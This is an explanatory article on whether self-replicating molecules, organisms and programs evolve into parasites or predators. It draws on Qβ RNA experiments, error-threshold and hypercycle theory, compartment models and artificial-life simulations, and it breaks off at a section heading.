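# Do self-replicating systems evolve to consume one another? Evidence from biology, artificial life and the theory of self-replicating machines

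## What does it mean for one replicator to consume another?

A replicator is anything that causes new copies of itself to form. Cells, viruses, certain molecules of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) and certain computer programs are all replicators. Engineers have also sketched machines that would build copies of themselves from raw material, although a physical machine that does the whole job is still a distant prospect. Copying is never perfect, and copies need matter, energy and room, all of which run short. Under those conditions, some replicators come to live at the expense of others. Biologists, chemists, computer scientists and writers on space travel have all faced the question of how far this goes, and in particular whether replicators tend to end up consuming one another.

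The RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, is about 4,200 letters long and carries the gene for one part of the enzyme that copies it. Copying errors occasionally produce a shorter molecule that lacks this gene but keeps the stretches where the enzyme binds. The short molecule cannot help make the enzyme, but as long as full-length molecules nearby do, the enzyme copies the short one too, and in less time because of its length. The short molecule therefore leaves more copies than the molecules it depends on.

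Such a molecule is a parasite, a variant that uses another replicator's copying machinery or resources while contributing none. A variant is a copy that differs from its parent in a way that its own copies inherit. Some programs also became parasites in Tierra, a world of self-copying programs that the ecologist Thomas Ray started around 1990. A predator destroys another replicator and uses its material, energy or space to copy itself, which the short RNA does not do. Evolving that ability is much harder than losing a gene.

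### What selection needs

In 1958 the British geneticist Lionel Penrose, who made self-copying models out of wood, defined a self-reproducing structure as one that brings about two or more structures of its own shape and size in "a suitable environment". *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter in a history of self-reproducing machines, reprints his definition. *The Next Evolution*, a later chapter of the same history, argues that copying always depends on the surroundings, and that the more they contribute, the simpler the structure can be. Other replicators are part of those surroundings, so a suitable environment for the short RNA is one that contains full-length RNA.

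Penrose's simplest model also shows that copying alone is not evolution. He laid two kinds of wooden block, A and B, loose in a channel and shook it. The blocks collided but never joined. When he first put in an A-B pair that was already hooked together, the loose blocks that struck it hooked up as A-B pairs too. A B-A pair produced only B-A pairs. The pairs copy themselves exactly and cannot turn into anything else. John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out the logic of self-reproducing machines in the late 1940s, set aside trivial copying, such as crystal growth, and asked for machines whose offspring would inherit mutations.

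Natural selection needs variation among the copies, inheritance of that variation, and differences between the variants in how many copies they leave. Where all three hold, the variants that leave more copies become more common. The Qβ case meets these conditions because a deletion shortens the molecule, its copies are also short, and short molecules are copied faster. The conditions don't depend on where the extra copies come from, so a variant that gains them by using spare resources better does as well as one that gains the same number by ruining its neighbour.

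### How much error a replicator can stand

Evolution needs copying errors because they supply variation, but above a certain error rate, called the error threshold, selection can no longer preserve a replicator's information. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit in 1971, in a theory of how the first self-copying molecules could have evolved.

Suppose a molecule has 100 letters. In each round every intact molecule yields two copies and then breaks down, while every faulty one yields only one. If the error rate is 1 per cent per letter, the chance that a copy is perfect is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. A hundred intact molecules make 200 copies, of which about 73 are intact. The next round leaves about 54, so the sequence is disappearing even though it copies twice as fast as its rivals. If the error rate is halved, about 61 per cent of copies are perfect, 100 intact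 molecules leave 121, and the sequence persists. In a population of fixed size it settles at roughly a fifth of the total, and its faulty descendants make up the rest.

More generally, an original that copies *s* times as fast as its mutants survives only if *s*(1 − *u*)^*L* is greater than 1, where *u* is the error rate per letter and *L* is the length. For small *u*, *L* therefore cannot exceed about ln(*s*)/*u*. For the molecule above, the maximum error rate is about 0.7 per cent per letter.

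The arithmetic assumes that mutants copy more slowly than the original. A parasite breaks that assumption, so a replicator can be below the threshold and still lose out to one. The cap on length probably matters for predators too. A parasite can arise by losing letters, but a predator needs instructions for reaching its victim, breaking it open and turning the contents into copies, and an error-prone copier may not be able to keep instructions that long. This gives some reason to expect parasites to evolve before predators, though it is an inference from the formula, not a finding, and it is weaker for computer worlds whose rules make it easy to overwrite a neighbour.

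### Evolution that does not settle down

Nils Aall Barricelli ran some of the first experiments in artificial evolution, at first by hand on graph paper and from 1953 on a computer in Princeton. He used a row of squares, each empty or holding a small whole number. In the earliest version, a number *n* copied itself into the square *n* places away, and when two copies landed in the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. Selection worked, and the row could adapt and reach a stable state, but Barricelli was dissatisfied because the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

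What he was missing is now called open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new kinds of replicator without settling into a final state. Life on Earth looks like an example. Researchers dispute whether any artificial system is one too, partly because they disagree on what would count. According to López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, some think a steady supply of novelty is enough, while others reserve the term for systems whose complexity can rise without a preset limit. *TerraLingua* (2026) traces the disagreement to a deeper problem, which is that most definitions require researchers to list in advance the kinds of thing to look for, while an open-ended system produces kinds nobody listed.

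The comparison with life on Earth has been less contentious. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, concluded that the biosphere's degree of open-endedness "remains out of reach" of the models available at the time. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, still found more agreement on the hallmarks of open-ended evolution than on what produces it.

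In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) simulated agents that move about a grid, eat one another, clone themselves with mutations and die. They made 20 runs of 2 million steps each and recorded how long each value of each heritable trait persisted. In 8 runs the accumulated total seemed to grow without limit, which passes the first test. No run passed the second test, which subtracts what chance would produce, estimated from a shadow population in which births and deaths fall on traits at random. The researchers judged the curves by eye, and they allow that counting individuals or species instead of trait values might change the result.

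Horiguchi and Sayama (2026) report continuing growth in *Hash Chemistry*, a family of much simpler models. In the recent versions, patterns of cells on a grid meet in pairs. A fixed formula gives each pattern an arbitrary score, and the higher-scoring pattern replaces the other with a copy of itself. There are far more possible large patterns than small ones, so a bigger pattern with a better score nearly always exists, and the patterns grew over the runs. However, this is growth in size under a scoring rule that the modellers fixed from outside, a limitation that Packard and colleagues had already noted in the original model. It seems that a few programs pass some test of open-endedness but none has matched the biosphere.

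If a system settles, the replicators that remain are the dominant ones. Otherwise, dominance may be temporary. Barricelli's later runs, which lasted thousands of generations, passed through a succession of dominant species.

### Four ways to gain at a rival's expense

The mildest way for one replicator to consume another is to compete for the same resource. When two strains of bacteria in a flask live on the same sugar, the strain that takes it up faster leaves less for the other, though the two never touch. Barricelli made such competition more formal in experiments of 1959 and 1960. He had changed his rules so that a number could copy itself only if another number was in a particular place nearby, and groups of numbers that depended on one another to copy had emerged. He called these groups symbioorganisms. When two of them tried to copy into the same square, the program played a game of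 Tac Tix between them, using part of each group's numbers as its strategy, and the winner took the square.

In at least one run of the same experiments, a parasite evolved that disrupted its host's further improvement. This kind of parasite needs its host alive and copying, so harming the host too much also harms the parasite.

Interference means harming or killing a rival without consuming it. Some strains of the gut bacterium *E. coli* release proteins called colicins, which kill related bacteria that lack the matching immunity. The colicin-producing strain gains the food and room that the dead bacteria no longer use, and does not need to feed on their bodies.

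Predation adds that step. *Bdellovibrio*, a small bacterium, gets inside a larger one, digests its contents and builds several new cells out of them. In de Pinho and Sinapayen's simulation, an agent with more energy than its prey simply absorbs all of the prey's energy, while a failed attack harms both. The agents try to eat everything their sensors detect, and the sensors take no account of the attacker's own traits, so cannibalism is possible.

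The line between interference and predation depends on where the victim's material goes, and it is not always sharp. A bacterium that poisons a neighbour and then absorbs what leaks out is partly a predator. The winning patterns in Hash Chemistry are also hard to classify. They take over the loser's space to make a copy, which makes them predators by the definition above, but they get no material or energy from the loser, and ordinary competition for space would look much the same.

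### A weaker claim and a stronger one

The claim that self-replicating systems evolve to consume one another can mean two things. The weaker version is that exploiters of some kind arise in nearly any system that copies itself imperfectly. The stronger version is that selection favours variants that eat their rivals, and that these variants come to dominate.

Evidence that replicators evolve into parasites is weak support for the claim that they evolve to eat one another. An RNA can become a parasite by losing a gene while keeping its binding site, which does not bring it closer to eating other replicators. To dominate, on a plain reading, is to make up most of the population or to drive out the rest. Wolves do not dominate deer in this sense, because they are far fewer than the deer they live on and have not driven them out, although they do affect which deer survive.

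It also matters whether eating had to evolve or was built into the model. In de Pinho and Sinapayen's world, agents can gain energy only by eating other agents, and in Hash Chemistry the winner of a contest copies itself over the loser by rule. Neither model can therefore show whether selection would have produced predation in a population that began without it. *Tapes Together Strong* (2026) is more informative on this point. Its self-copying programs developed non-destructive strategies and kept them, which counts against the stronger claim as a universal rule.

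### Where the question came from

The idea that machines might evolve is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared, Samuel Butler sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He thought that people were creating their own successors (Taylor and Dorin, 2018, *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*). By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he feared that machines were parasites on humans, preying on their love of material comfort while people did the work of breeding them.

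Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, came closer to the modern statement. In a talk to a Cambridge debating club around 1867, he described a machine that could make others like itself. Its descendants would vary slightly, those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily, and natural selection would follow by purely mechanical means. Marshall's machines do not take fuel from one another. The crystallographer J. D. Bernal introduced competition in 1929, when he imagined self-reproducing space habitats that multiply until they compete for sunlight and asteroid material and some leave for other stars. Later writers on self-replicating probes asked whether the probes might hunt each other.

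The idea of replicators eating one another entered the discussion through the study of life's origin. In the 1920s the Russian biochemist Alexander Oparin pictured the first organisms as lumps of gel that absorbed organic substances from the sea, grew, broke apart and passed on their structure. He thought that when the food ran low, they could survive only by eating weaker neighbours or by developing a way to live on simple inorganic compounds. This is close to the stronger claim, except that it allows an alternative to eating others, which green plants took.

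Barricelli and Penrose also had the origin of life in mind. Barricelli was looking for cooperation, because he wanted to explore the theory that genes descend from independent organisms that had joined together, but he found parasites as well. He published his first paper on the experiments in Italian in 1954, and Taylor (2026) announced an English version in *Barricelli translation and commentary published with free access!*

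In 1956, the American mathematician Edward Moore proposed an "artificial living plant" that would make copies of itself from air, water and soil. He advised against letting it evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". *The Next Evolution* warns more bluntly that evolving physical replicators could destroy the living world by depriving it of matter, energy and space. Competition would be enough to do this, without anything eating anything else.

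## Why do systems that copy themselves produce parasites?

A replicase, an enzyme that copies RNA, recognises its target by a small part of the molecule called the recognition signal. In many viruses a short sequence at the end of the genome is enough, and once the enzyme has attached there it copies whatever follows. The gene for the replicase is elsewhere on the molecule and is far longer than the signal, so the shortened Qβ RNA could lose the gene and still be copied.

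The replicase drifts free and copies any molecule with the right signal, so selection does little to improve it. A molecule with a better replicase gene speeds up the copying of everything around it, parasites included, whereas a molecule with a stronger signal increases only its own copying. Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2009), in *Multilevel Selection in Models of Prebiotic Evolution II*, describe another disadvantage for hosts, which applies even when host and parasite are equally long. In their model the replicase is itself an RNA molecule, as it may have been before proteins existed, and it can't be copied while it is copying something else. Parasites avoid this delay because they never copy other molecules.

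### Five doublings

Suppose a parasite is one fifth as long as its host and the replicase adds letters at a constant speed. The replicase can copy five parasites in the time it needs to copy one host, so the parasites double five times while the hosts double once. Each time the hosts double, the parasites multiply by 2^5 = 32, and the ratio of parasites to hosts rises sixteenfold. Starting from one parasite among a million hosts, the parasites catch up after about five host doublings, because 16^5 is about a million. By then there are 32 million hosts and about 34 million parasites. One host doubling later, the parasites outnumber the hosts by nearly 17 to 1. Starting from one in a billion would delay the crossing by only two and a half host doublings, so the rarity of the deletion hardly matters.

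The constant speed is a simplification, because the replicase also needs time to find, attach to and release each molecule. That time does not shrink with length, which would reduce the parasite's lead. Even so, real molecules have gained a larger speed advantage than the one in the example. In the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman's test-tube experiments with Qβ RNA, the RNA shrank to a fifth of its original length and copied 15 times as fast, according to *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World* (Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues, 2017). At that speed the crossing would come before one and a half host doublings.

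The calculation also assumes unlimited replicase and building blocks. Once parasites tie up most of the replicase, the hosts make few copies of themselves and little new replicase. The old replicase breaks down, and all copying stops. In Takeuchi and Hogeweg's well-mixed population, where any molecule could meet any other, parasites evolved to be more and more harmful until the whole system died out.

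### The hypercycle and Maynard Smith's objection

Before good enzymes existed, copying must have been so inaccurate that the error threshold limited a molecule to about 100 letters, which researchers assume is too short to encode the copying machinery. Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster proposed spreading the information over several short molecules, but these would compete, and the fastest would displace the rest. To prevent this, each molecule in their scheme, the hypercycle, copies itself with help from the one before it, so that A speeds up the copying of B, B that of C, and C that of A. No member can displace the others, because its growth depends on how much of its helper there is. In *The Hypercycle*, Eigen and Schuster (1978) concluded that among the networks they studied, this circular arrangement was necessary to keep the information stable. As Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz (2016)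 explain in *Hypercycle*, the theory also held that parasites would not threaten the cycle, because its members boost one another's growth and so outgrow the parasites.

In 1979 the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith objected that the help each member of the cycle gives is altruistic, so selection does not maintain it. Suppose A helps B and B helps C. B grows at a rate *k* times the amount of A, and a mutant of B receives help from A at a rate *k*′ but does nothing for C. The ratio of mutant to original then grows at the rate (*k*′ − *k*) times the amount of A. If the mutant receives even slightly more help than B, it displaces B, C loses its helper and the cycle fails. If it receives less, it dies out. The formula does not include what either version does for C, so selection between them does not depend on it.

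This also partly reconciles the two positions. The hypercycle withstands parasites that attract only weak help, but continuing mutation will sooner or later produce one that attracts enough help to destroy it.

Szilágyi and colleagues describe another kind of mutant, which speeds up the copying of the wrong molecule. If a mutant of A speeds up C directly, A and C form a shorter cycle that grows at the expense of the longer one, and B's information is lost. Long cycles are fragile even without such mutants. In cycles with five or more members, the amounts swing up and down, and if a scarce member vanishes by chance, the others can die out too. Szilágyi and colleagues conclude that "it is time to put this model to rest".

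### A parasite-proof molecule

A deletion produces a parasite only if the replicase gene and the recognition signal are separate. In *Inevitability of the emergence and persistence of genetic parasites*, Koonin, Wolf and Katsnelson (2017) use a thought experiment to examine what happens if they are not. They start with a molecule that carries both, is occasionally miscopied and draws on a limited supply of building blocks. As long as the signal is shorter than the whole molecule, a deletion can remove part of the gene without damaging the signal, which produces a parasite. The only safe design has a signal as long as the molecule. The replicase then compares every letter with a stored pattern and rejects anything incomplete, so a molecule with a deletion leaves no descendants.

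When such molecules multiply without parasites, checking every letter uses resources and brings no immediate benefit. A variant whose replicase checks slightly less therefore needs fewer resources to copy itself and displaces its relatives. Mutation also tends to reduce checking, because there is only one way to check everything and many ways to check less. But part of the variant's gene now lies outside the signal its replicase checks, so deletions there produce working parasites. The same reasoning applies to every kind of defence, because a perfect one would have to reject anything other than an exact copy of the host, which again amounts to a full-length signal.

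One step looks weak, because a replicase that accepted only perfect copies would also reject the laxer variant, which could then never spread. Koonin and colleagues assume that small changes alter how well a signal works without abolishing it. Eric van Nimwegen, one of three reviewers whose reports the journal printed, questioned this, suggesting that working versions might be isolated from one another, with no path of small mutations between them. Koonin and colleagues replied that real recognition signals are short and change easily. That is a good answer for RNA, but it doesn't cover every conceivable replicator, and they accept that their model doesn't either.

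The argument also depends on checking being a burden to the host. Yitzhak Pilpel, another reviewer, asked whether a signal inside the replicase gene might protect the host without burdening it. Koonin and colleagues answered that partial overlap is not protection, since any stretch of the gene outside the signal can still be lost. They used Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, to argue that checking is a burden. Van Nimwegen thought the physics irrelevant, because replicators use energy all the time and evolution need not minimise it. He accepted the evolutionary argument without it, and Koonin and colleagues changed "thermodynamic" instability to "evolutionary" instability in their title. Microbial genomes provide better evidence of the burden, since they lose defence genes more often than other kinds of genes.

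Van Nimwegen and colleagues also described how some perfectly defended hosts could last, though they saw no evidence that this is plausible. If these hosts live alongside poorly defended ones that keep the parasites going, the defence still gives them a net advantage. If this does happen, the claim that a parasite-proof replicator can exist only briefly is false, but the population as a whole still has parasites.

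Living things fit the prediction well. Nearly all cells carry viruses or other genetic parasites. The exceptions are some bacteria that live inside other organisms and have lost most of their genes. In most environments, virus particles outnumber cells by 10 to 100 to 1. Iranzo, Puigbo and colleagues (2016), in *Inevitability of Genetic Parasites*, suggest a further reason why microbes cannot get rid of parasites. Microbes pick up genes from one another, which counteracts the slow build-up of harmful mutations, but parasites spread by the same route. They estimate that a population that reduced this exchange enough to eliminate its parasites would deteriorate as harmful mutations built up.

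Parasites also compete with one another, and among the simplest ones, shorter parasites copy faster. This competition favors shortening until only the recognition signal remains. Viroids, small RNAs that cause disease in plants and carry no genes for proteins, come close to this limit. Parasites can also acquire parasites. *Biomathematical enzyme kinetics model of prebiotic autocatalytic RNA networks* (2025) describes a model in which copying a parasite sometimes yields an even smaller RNA that lives off the parasite. In this model, the host gains some protection when the two form useless complexes.

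### Collapse or coexistence

Koonin and colleagues put numbers to the argument with a pair of equations, one for hosts and one for parasites. A host molecule must meet another host to copy itself, one acting as replicase and the other as template, so host growth depends on the square of the number of hosts. A parasite must also meet a host, and then copies *q* times as fast. Both decay, and both draw on the same resources. A defence of strength *e* divides the parasite's copying rate by 1 + *e* and the host's own by 1 + *αe*, where *α* is the cost of the defence. If the two decay equally fast, the defence keeps out a rare parasite only when

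(1 + *e*)/(1 + *αe*) > *q*.

For the parasite with a fivefold advantage, *q* is 5. If *α* is 0.1, the defence must have a strength of more than 8, which slows the parasite at least ninefold and the host 1.8-fold. The left-hand side can never exceed 1/*α*, so if *α* is 0.2 or more, no defence is strong enough. Once a defence has eliminated the parasite, hosts without it copy 1.8 times as fast as hosts with it and take over, leaving the population unprotected against the next parasite.

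Berezovskaya, Karev and colleagues (2018), in *Stable coevolutionary regimes for genetic parasites and their hosts*, searched the same equations for every steady state and worked out which are stable. The team included all three researchers who proposed the thought experiment, so the paper extends their argument but does not independently check it. Host and parasite never coexist stably in this model. A parasite whose advantage is below the limit set by the defence dies out, and one above it drives the hosts to extinction and then disappears itself. Adding a term for the harm the parasite does to hosts it meets creates points of balance, but the slightest disturbance upsets them.

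Host and parasite can coexist in the revised model because the parasite gets its materials from the host, as many viruses do, so its growth depends only on how many hosts there are and not on what remains in the surroundings. Parasites of intermediate speed then settle into a steady balance with their hosts or into regular cycles, while faster ones still cause collapse. These intermediate speeds are all below the speed at which the simplest model collapses, so the change saves parasites that the host's defence would otherwise have wiped out. A host with no defence collapses in both versions if host and parasite decay at the same rate.

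How far the collapses can be trusted depends on whether the squared term is realistic. It means that hosts must meet to copy, so a sparse population decays faster than it can replace itself, and total extinction is always possible. Alex Best, who reviewed the 2018 paper, found this an odd starting point. It makes sense for loose RNA molecules that copy one another, but not for cells that divide on their own. *A Ratio-Dependent Model of Replicator-Genetic Parasite Coevolution* (2021) starts from equations closer to the standard predator-prey equations and makes the outcome depend on the ratio of hosts to parasites. Over a large range of conditions, the parasite-free state is again unstable, and the system ends in either lasting coexistence or the extinction of both.

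Molecules can survive faster-copying parasites without any defence if each new copy sticks to its template. Neither can serve as a template until they separate, and the more common a molecule is, the larger the share of it that is stuck. Growth is then proportional to the square root of the amount present. A variant that copies five times as fast as its rival ends up 25 times as common, but the rival persists. Szilágyi and colleagues think this drawback is too great, because a system in which nothing dies out cannot replace worse molecules with better ones.

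### Compartments

All the collapses above happen in well-mixed populations. A membrane or droplet changes the result because parasites inside it can use only the replicase enclosed with them. In 1987 Eörs Szathmáry and László Demeter developed this idea into the stochastic corrector model. Small groups of molecules grow inside compartments, and within each compartment the faster-copying kinds become more common. A compartment grows best when it holds a good mixture. Once it reaches a certain size, it splits and its molecules are divided at random between the two halves. Some halves receive a better mixture than the parent had, so they grow faster and split sooner. This offsets the spread of faster-copying molecules within compartments.

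A random split is likely to leave one half with few parasites only if the compartment holds few molecules. Suppose a compartment holds four hosts and four parasites and splits into equal halves. The chance that a given half receives no more than one parasite among its four molecules is 17 in 70, or about 24 per cent. If the compartment holds 40 of each, the chance that a given half receives no more than 10 parasites among its 40 molecules, the same proportion, is about 7 in a million. In a large compartment, the split barely changes the proportion of parasites, so they take over as they would in a flask. The model also requires that few molecules leak between compartments.

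Within those limits, the correction can almost eliminate parasites. In the simulations of *Evolution of linkage and genome expansion in protocells* (2020), a quarter of the molecules were initially parasites that copied 50 per cent faster than the useful genes. Their share began to fall in the second generation of compartments, and they had practically disappeared after about 16 generations. Matsumura and colleagues first illustrated the idea with real molecules in 2016, according to *Survival of Self-Replicating Molecules under Transient Compartmentalization with Natural Selection* (2019).

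Compartments do not remove the error threshold, though, and they cannot easily maintain many different kinds of molecule. In *The dynamics of prebiotic take-off* (2025), a compartment model started from a random pool of RNA could sustain a population with three to five kinds of essential molecule, but no more. Larger sets persisted only when the model started from a community that had already evolved on a mineral surface. *The first major transition* (Koonin, 2026) argues that protocells carrying replicators can displace empty ones only if copying is tied to the division of the protocell. This link partly suppresses selection for the fastest copier.

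### Waves

Molecules spread over a surface can limit parasites without any walls. Maarten Boerlijst and Paulien Hogeweg showed this in 1991 by simulating a hypercycle on a grid in which molecules interacted only with their neighbours. Cycles of five or more members formed rotating spirals. The arms of a spiral move outward, so only molecules near its centre leave lasting descendants. A parasite that appears in an arm travels to the outer edge and decays there. One that lands at the centre can kill the spiral, but neighbouring spirals then take over its space. Selection thus acts on whole spirals and can favour mutants that do worse as individuals (Boerlijst and Hogeweg, 1995, *Attractors and Spatial Patterns in Hypercycles with Negative Interactions*).

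In a model from the same 1995 paper, each member of the cycle could kill the member that helped it. When the killing outweighed the help, the cycle tended to break up, and what remained could behave like a food chain of predators and prey. Because the killing was built into the rules, the result shows how predation affects a cooperative cycle, not whether predation would evolve.

Spirals have weaknesses too. They turn more slowly the more members a cycle has, so selection among spirals tends to shorten the cycle. A useful new molecule can establish itself only near the centre of a spiral, which is also the only place where a parasite is fatal. According to *Evolution of complexity in RNA-like replicator systems* (2008), spirals also fail to form if the members differ too much from one another, and continuing mutation makes them differ. Hogeweg's 2025 course notes, *Eco-evolutionary dynamics*,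 still list this as the reason why spirals don't solve the error threshold.

Less regular waves have proved more robust, and they don't need a hypercycle. Takeuchi and Hogeweg simulated one kind of replicase and one kind of parasite, first inside compartments and then on an open surface. On the surface, the replicases spread into empty space at the front of a travelling wave, and the parasites followed at the back, killing off the local population and leaving empty space again. New waves began when a few replicases escaped the parasites. They escaped more often where the parasites were mild, so mild parasites spread with more new waves, even though harsher ones outcompeted them within each wave. Compartments produced a similar balance in a different way. The parasites in each compartment grew harsher over time until the compartment died or stopped dividing, and every surviving compartment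 descended from ones whose parasites had been mild.

Selection did not make the parasites as mild as possible, because on the surface a very mild strain left so little empty space between waves that harsher strains could move in and displace it. The surviving parasites spent much of their time folded up, a state in which the replicase cannot copy them. The compartment model gave folding a built-in use, since folded parasites helped the membrane grow, but folding also evolved on the surface, where it had no such use.

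The hosts changed as well. *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation* (2016) held the parasites' advantage fixed and let the replicases evolve how readily they bind to other molecules. Strong parasites selected for replicases that bind more readily, even though binding less would give parasites fewer chances to be copied. The parasites cleared space, and the replicases that bound and copied most readily spread into it fastest.

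## What happens when replicating molecules evolve in the laboratory?

In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), at the University of Illinois, tested how the RNA of the virus Qβ would evolve if it only had to multiply quickly. They mixed the RNA with purified replicase and building blocks, let the enzyme copy it for 20 minutes, and started the next tube with a small sample of the product. Over 74 transfers they cut the copying time in steps to 5 minutes, so that the molecules reaching the next tube were mostly those completed first.

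The tubes produced no infectious RNA after the fourth transfer. By the ninth, none of the product was as long as the original, and by the end the RNA had lost 83 per cent of its length. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, it had lost all its genes but kept the sequence that the replicase recognises. The enzyme now produced 2.6 times as much RNA per minute. Each molecule was only 17 per cent as long, so the enzyme made about 15 times as many molecules per minute (2.6 divided by 0.17). Shorter length alone would explain only a sixfold gain, so Mills and colleagues suggested that the surviving RNA also worked better with the enzyme.

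Levisohn and Spiegelman (1969), in *Further Extracellular Darwinian Experiments with Replicating RNA Molecules*, put the final length of the RNA at 550 letters, out of the roughly 3,600 they then attributed to the virus. Later accounts, such as *Viruses and Evolution*, often give 218 letters, which does not fit these measurements.

The experimenters supplied the replicase in the test tube, so no RNA depended on any other and the short one was not a parasite. The longer RNAs disappeared because they were copied more slowly. In an infected cell, the short RNA would be a parasite because only the viral RNA encodes the replicase.

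Levisohn and Spiegelman then asked whether selection could favour anything besides shortness. They kept one of the four building blocks scarce for 50 transfers and obtained a variant that doubled in 1.16 minutes under those conditions, compared with 1.81 minutes for an earlier fast variant. Its length and overall composition had hardly changed, and it also copied faster when any of the other three building blocks was scarce. It gained by competing better for a shared resource. It had few other ways to gain, because the tubes contained no machinery for making proteins. Genes therefore had no effect, and selection could act only on how well each molecule worked with the enzyme.

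### Putting the gene back

Norikazu Ichihashi, Tetsuya Yomo and their colleagues in Japan built a system in which replication depends on a gene carried by the RNA. The gene encodes the main part of Qβ replicase, and a purified set of components from *E. coli* reads it and makes the protein. The host RNA is about 2,000 letters long, but deletions during copying produce parasites of about 220 letters that lack the gene.

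In *Host–parasite oscillation dynamics and evolution in a compartmentalized RNA replication system* (2016), Bansho, Furubayashi and colleagues ran this system in bulk solution, where all the molecules share one volume, and in water-in-oil droplets about two thousandths of a millimetre across. Every five hours they diluted the mixture fivefold with fresh supplies. Both versions began with only hosts, but parasites appeared within 5 to 10 hours and eventually outnumbered them by about 100 to 1. Dilution then removed both hosts and parasites faster than the replicase could replace them. In bulk, both fell below detection and never recovered. In droplets, both recovered after about 45 hours, increased until about hour 70 and then declined again, in a cycle like that of predators and prey.

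Droplets make this difference in two ways. When hosts are rare in bulk solution, the little replicase they make spreads through the whole volume and seldom meets an RNA to copy. A droplet holding a single host keeps that host's replicase nearby, at a concentration at least 40 times higher. Droplets also separate hosts from parasites. Bansho and colleagues considered a case in which parasites outnumbered hosts 100 to 1 and there was on average one parasite for every four droplets. If molecules enter droplets at random, 78 per cent of hosts (a fraction e^(−0.25)) land in a droplet with no parasite and can replicate undisturbed.

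Bansho and colleagues mixed the original hosts, and hosts that had evolved for 43 rounds (215 hours), with a hundredfold excess of parasites. The parasites suppressed the original host, but the evolved host reached almost the same amount as the parasites. Most of the difference was due to the replicase. The evolved replicase copied both the original and the evolved host but made no detectable copies of the parasite. Such an enzyme could spread because, in a droplet, it mostly benefits the RNA that encodes it.

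### Droplets that last for one round

Droplets give less protection when parasites can multiply without a host. *Transient compartmentalization of RNA replicators prevents extinction due to parasites* (Matsumura, Kun and colleagues, 2016) tests whether temporary compartments, which form, break open and release their contents into a common pool, can keep a ribozyme, an RNA that acts as an enzyme, from dying out. The ribozyme in this experiment cuts another RNA. It does not make replicase, so the researchers supplied the replicase.

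In bulk solution, shorter parasites that were copied faster had eliminated the ribozyme by the fourth round. Spreading the molecules over about a million droplets and pooling them after each round delayed the loss only until about the seventh round, because a droplet full of parasites added as much RNA to the pool as any other. When a machine sorted the droplets and passed on only those with ribozyme activity, the ribozyme was still abundant in the ninth round. More than 86 per cent of the droplets that contained copied RNA showed its activity in that round.

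The sorting worked best when each droplet started with few molecules. After the ninth round, the ribozyme made up 28 per cent of the RNA when droplets started with an average of about seven molecules, and 83 per cent when they started with an average of 0.6. Matsumura and colleagues began one experiment with four parasites for every ribozyme. The parasite copied 1.46 times as fast as the ribozyme, but three rounds of sorting raised the ribozyme's share from 19 to 92 per cent.

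Some parasites always remained. In the researchers' model of the experiment, a parasite that copied 1.6 times as fast as the ribozyme took over in bulk solution. With sorting, the most common parasite copied only 1.18 times as fast. A faster parasite leaves too little ribozyme in its droplet, so the machine discards the droplet and the parasite with it. Takeuchi and Hogeweg's simulated compartments kept parasites mild for much the same reason.

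Because the researchers imposed the selection here, the result is limited evidence about nature. They argue that the same thing would happen wherever groups richer in useful molecules contributed more copies to the pool. The Japanese system meets that condition without sorting, since a droplet without a host usually makes no replicase and so produces no copies.

### Hosts and parasites change in turn

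Bansho and colleagues had seen the hosts adapt but no clear response from the parasites. Furubayashi, Ueda and colleagues (2020), in *Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution*, therefore continued the droplet experiment to 120 rounds (600 hours), with about two billion droplets in each round. The swings in host and parasite numbers became less regular, hosts became more abundant, and two new kinds of parasite appeared after about round 90. All the RNA descended from a single host sequence.

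The researchers tested whether the hosts and parasites were adapting to each other by mixing equal amounts of the most common host and parasite from different rounds for three hours.

| Host | Parasite | Growth of the parasite |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Round 13, about 220 letters | About 200-fold |
| Round 99 | Round 13, about 220 letters | Negligible |
| Round 99 | Round 99, about 1,070 letters | About 20-fold |
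| Round 115 | Round 99, about 1,070 letters | Less than twofold |
| Round 115 | Round 115, about 510 letters | About 20-fold |
| Round 99 | Round 115, about 510 letters | Hardly any |

The original host did not double alongside the first parasite, while the host from round 99 grew about 700-fold alongside that same parasite. Each new parasite could multiply with the host of its own time. The last line shows that the parasite from round 115 was not a better parasite in general, since the older host's replicase hardly copied it. The later parasites also did much less damage than the first. The host from round 99 grew about 1,000-fold alongside the parasite of its own round.

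The new parasites were longer than the first one, although the replicase copies shorter RNA faster. Furubayashi and colleagues think the evolved replicase had come to depend partly on a recognition site in the middle of its own gene. The first parasite lacks that site, but the new ones kept part of it, along with a long stretch of the gene. If this is right, it fits Koonin and colleagues' argument that deletions can still produce parasites when a host's replicase recognizes more of the gene.

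Parasites also evolved in ways that hosts could not. The first kind of parasite persisted as a separate lineage to the end and accumulated 18 common mutations that never became common in hosts. Some of these were in a region where changes would probably interfere with making the replicase, but parasites lack the replicase gene and so are not constrained by this. Furubayashi and colleagues suggest that parasites can thus bring new genetic information into a population. In the group's earlier work, the RNA was kept so dilute that parasites seldom arose. The host evolved in one direction, and its evolution soon slowed.

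All these results come from a single run, and they may depend partly on the choice of enzyme. Purified Qβ replicase is known for producing small, fast-copying RNAs even without added RNA. In the same test, the replicase of a related virus, MS2, produced none in 75 minutes (*In vitro characterisation of the MS2 RNA polymerase complex reveals host factors*). This suggests that parasites appear more readily with some enzymes than with others, though the test did not involve deletions from a host.

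### One molecule becomes a network

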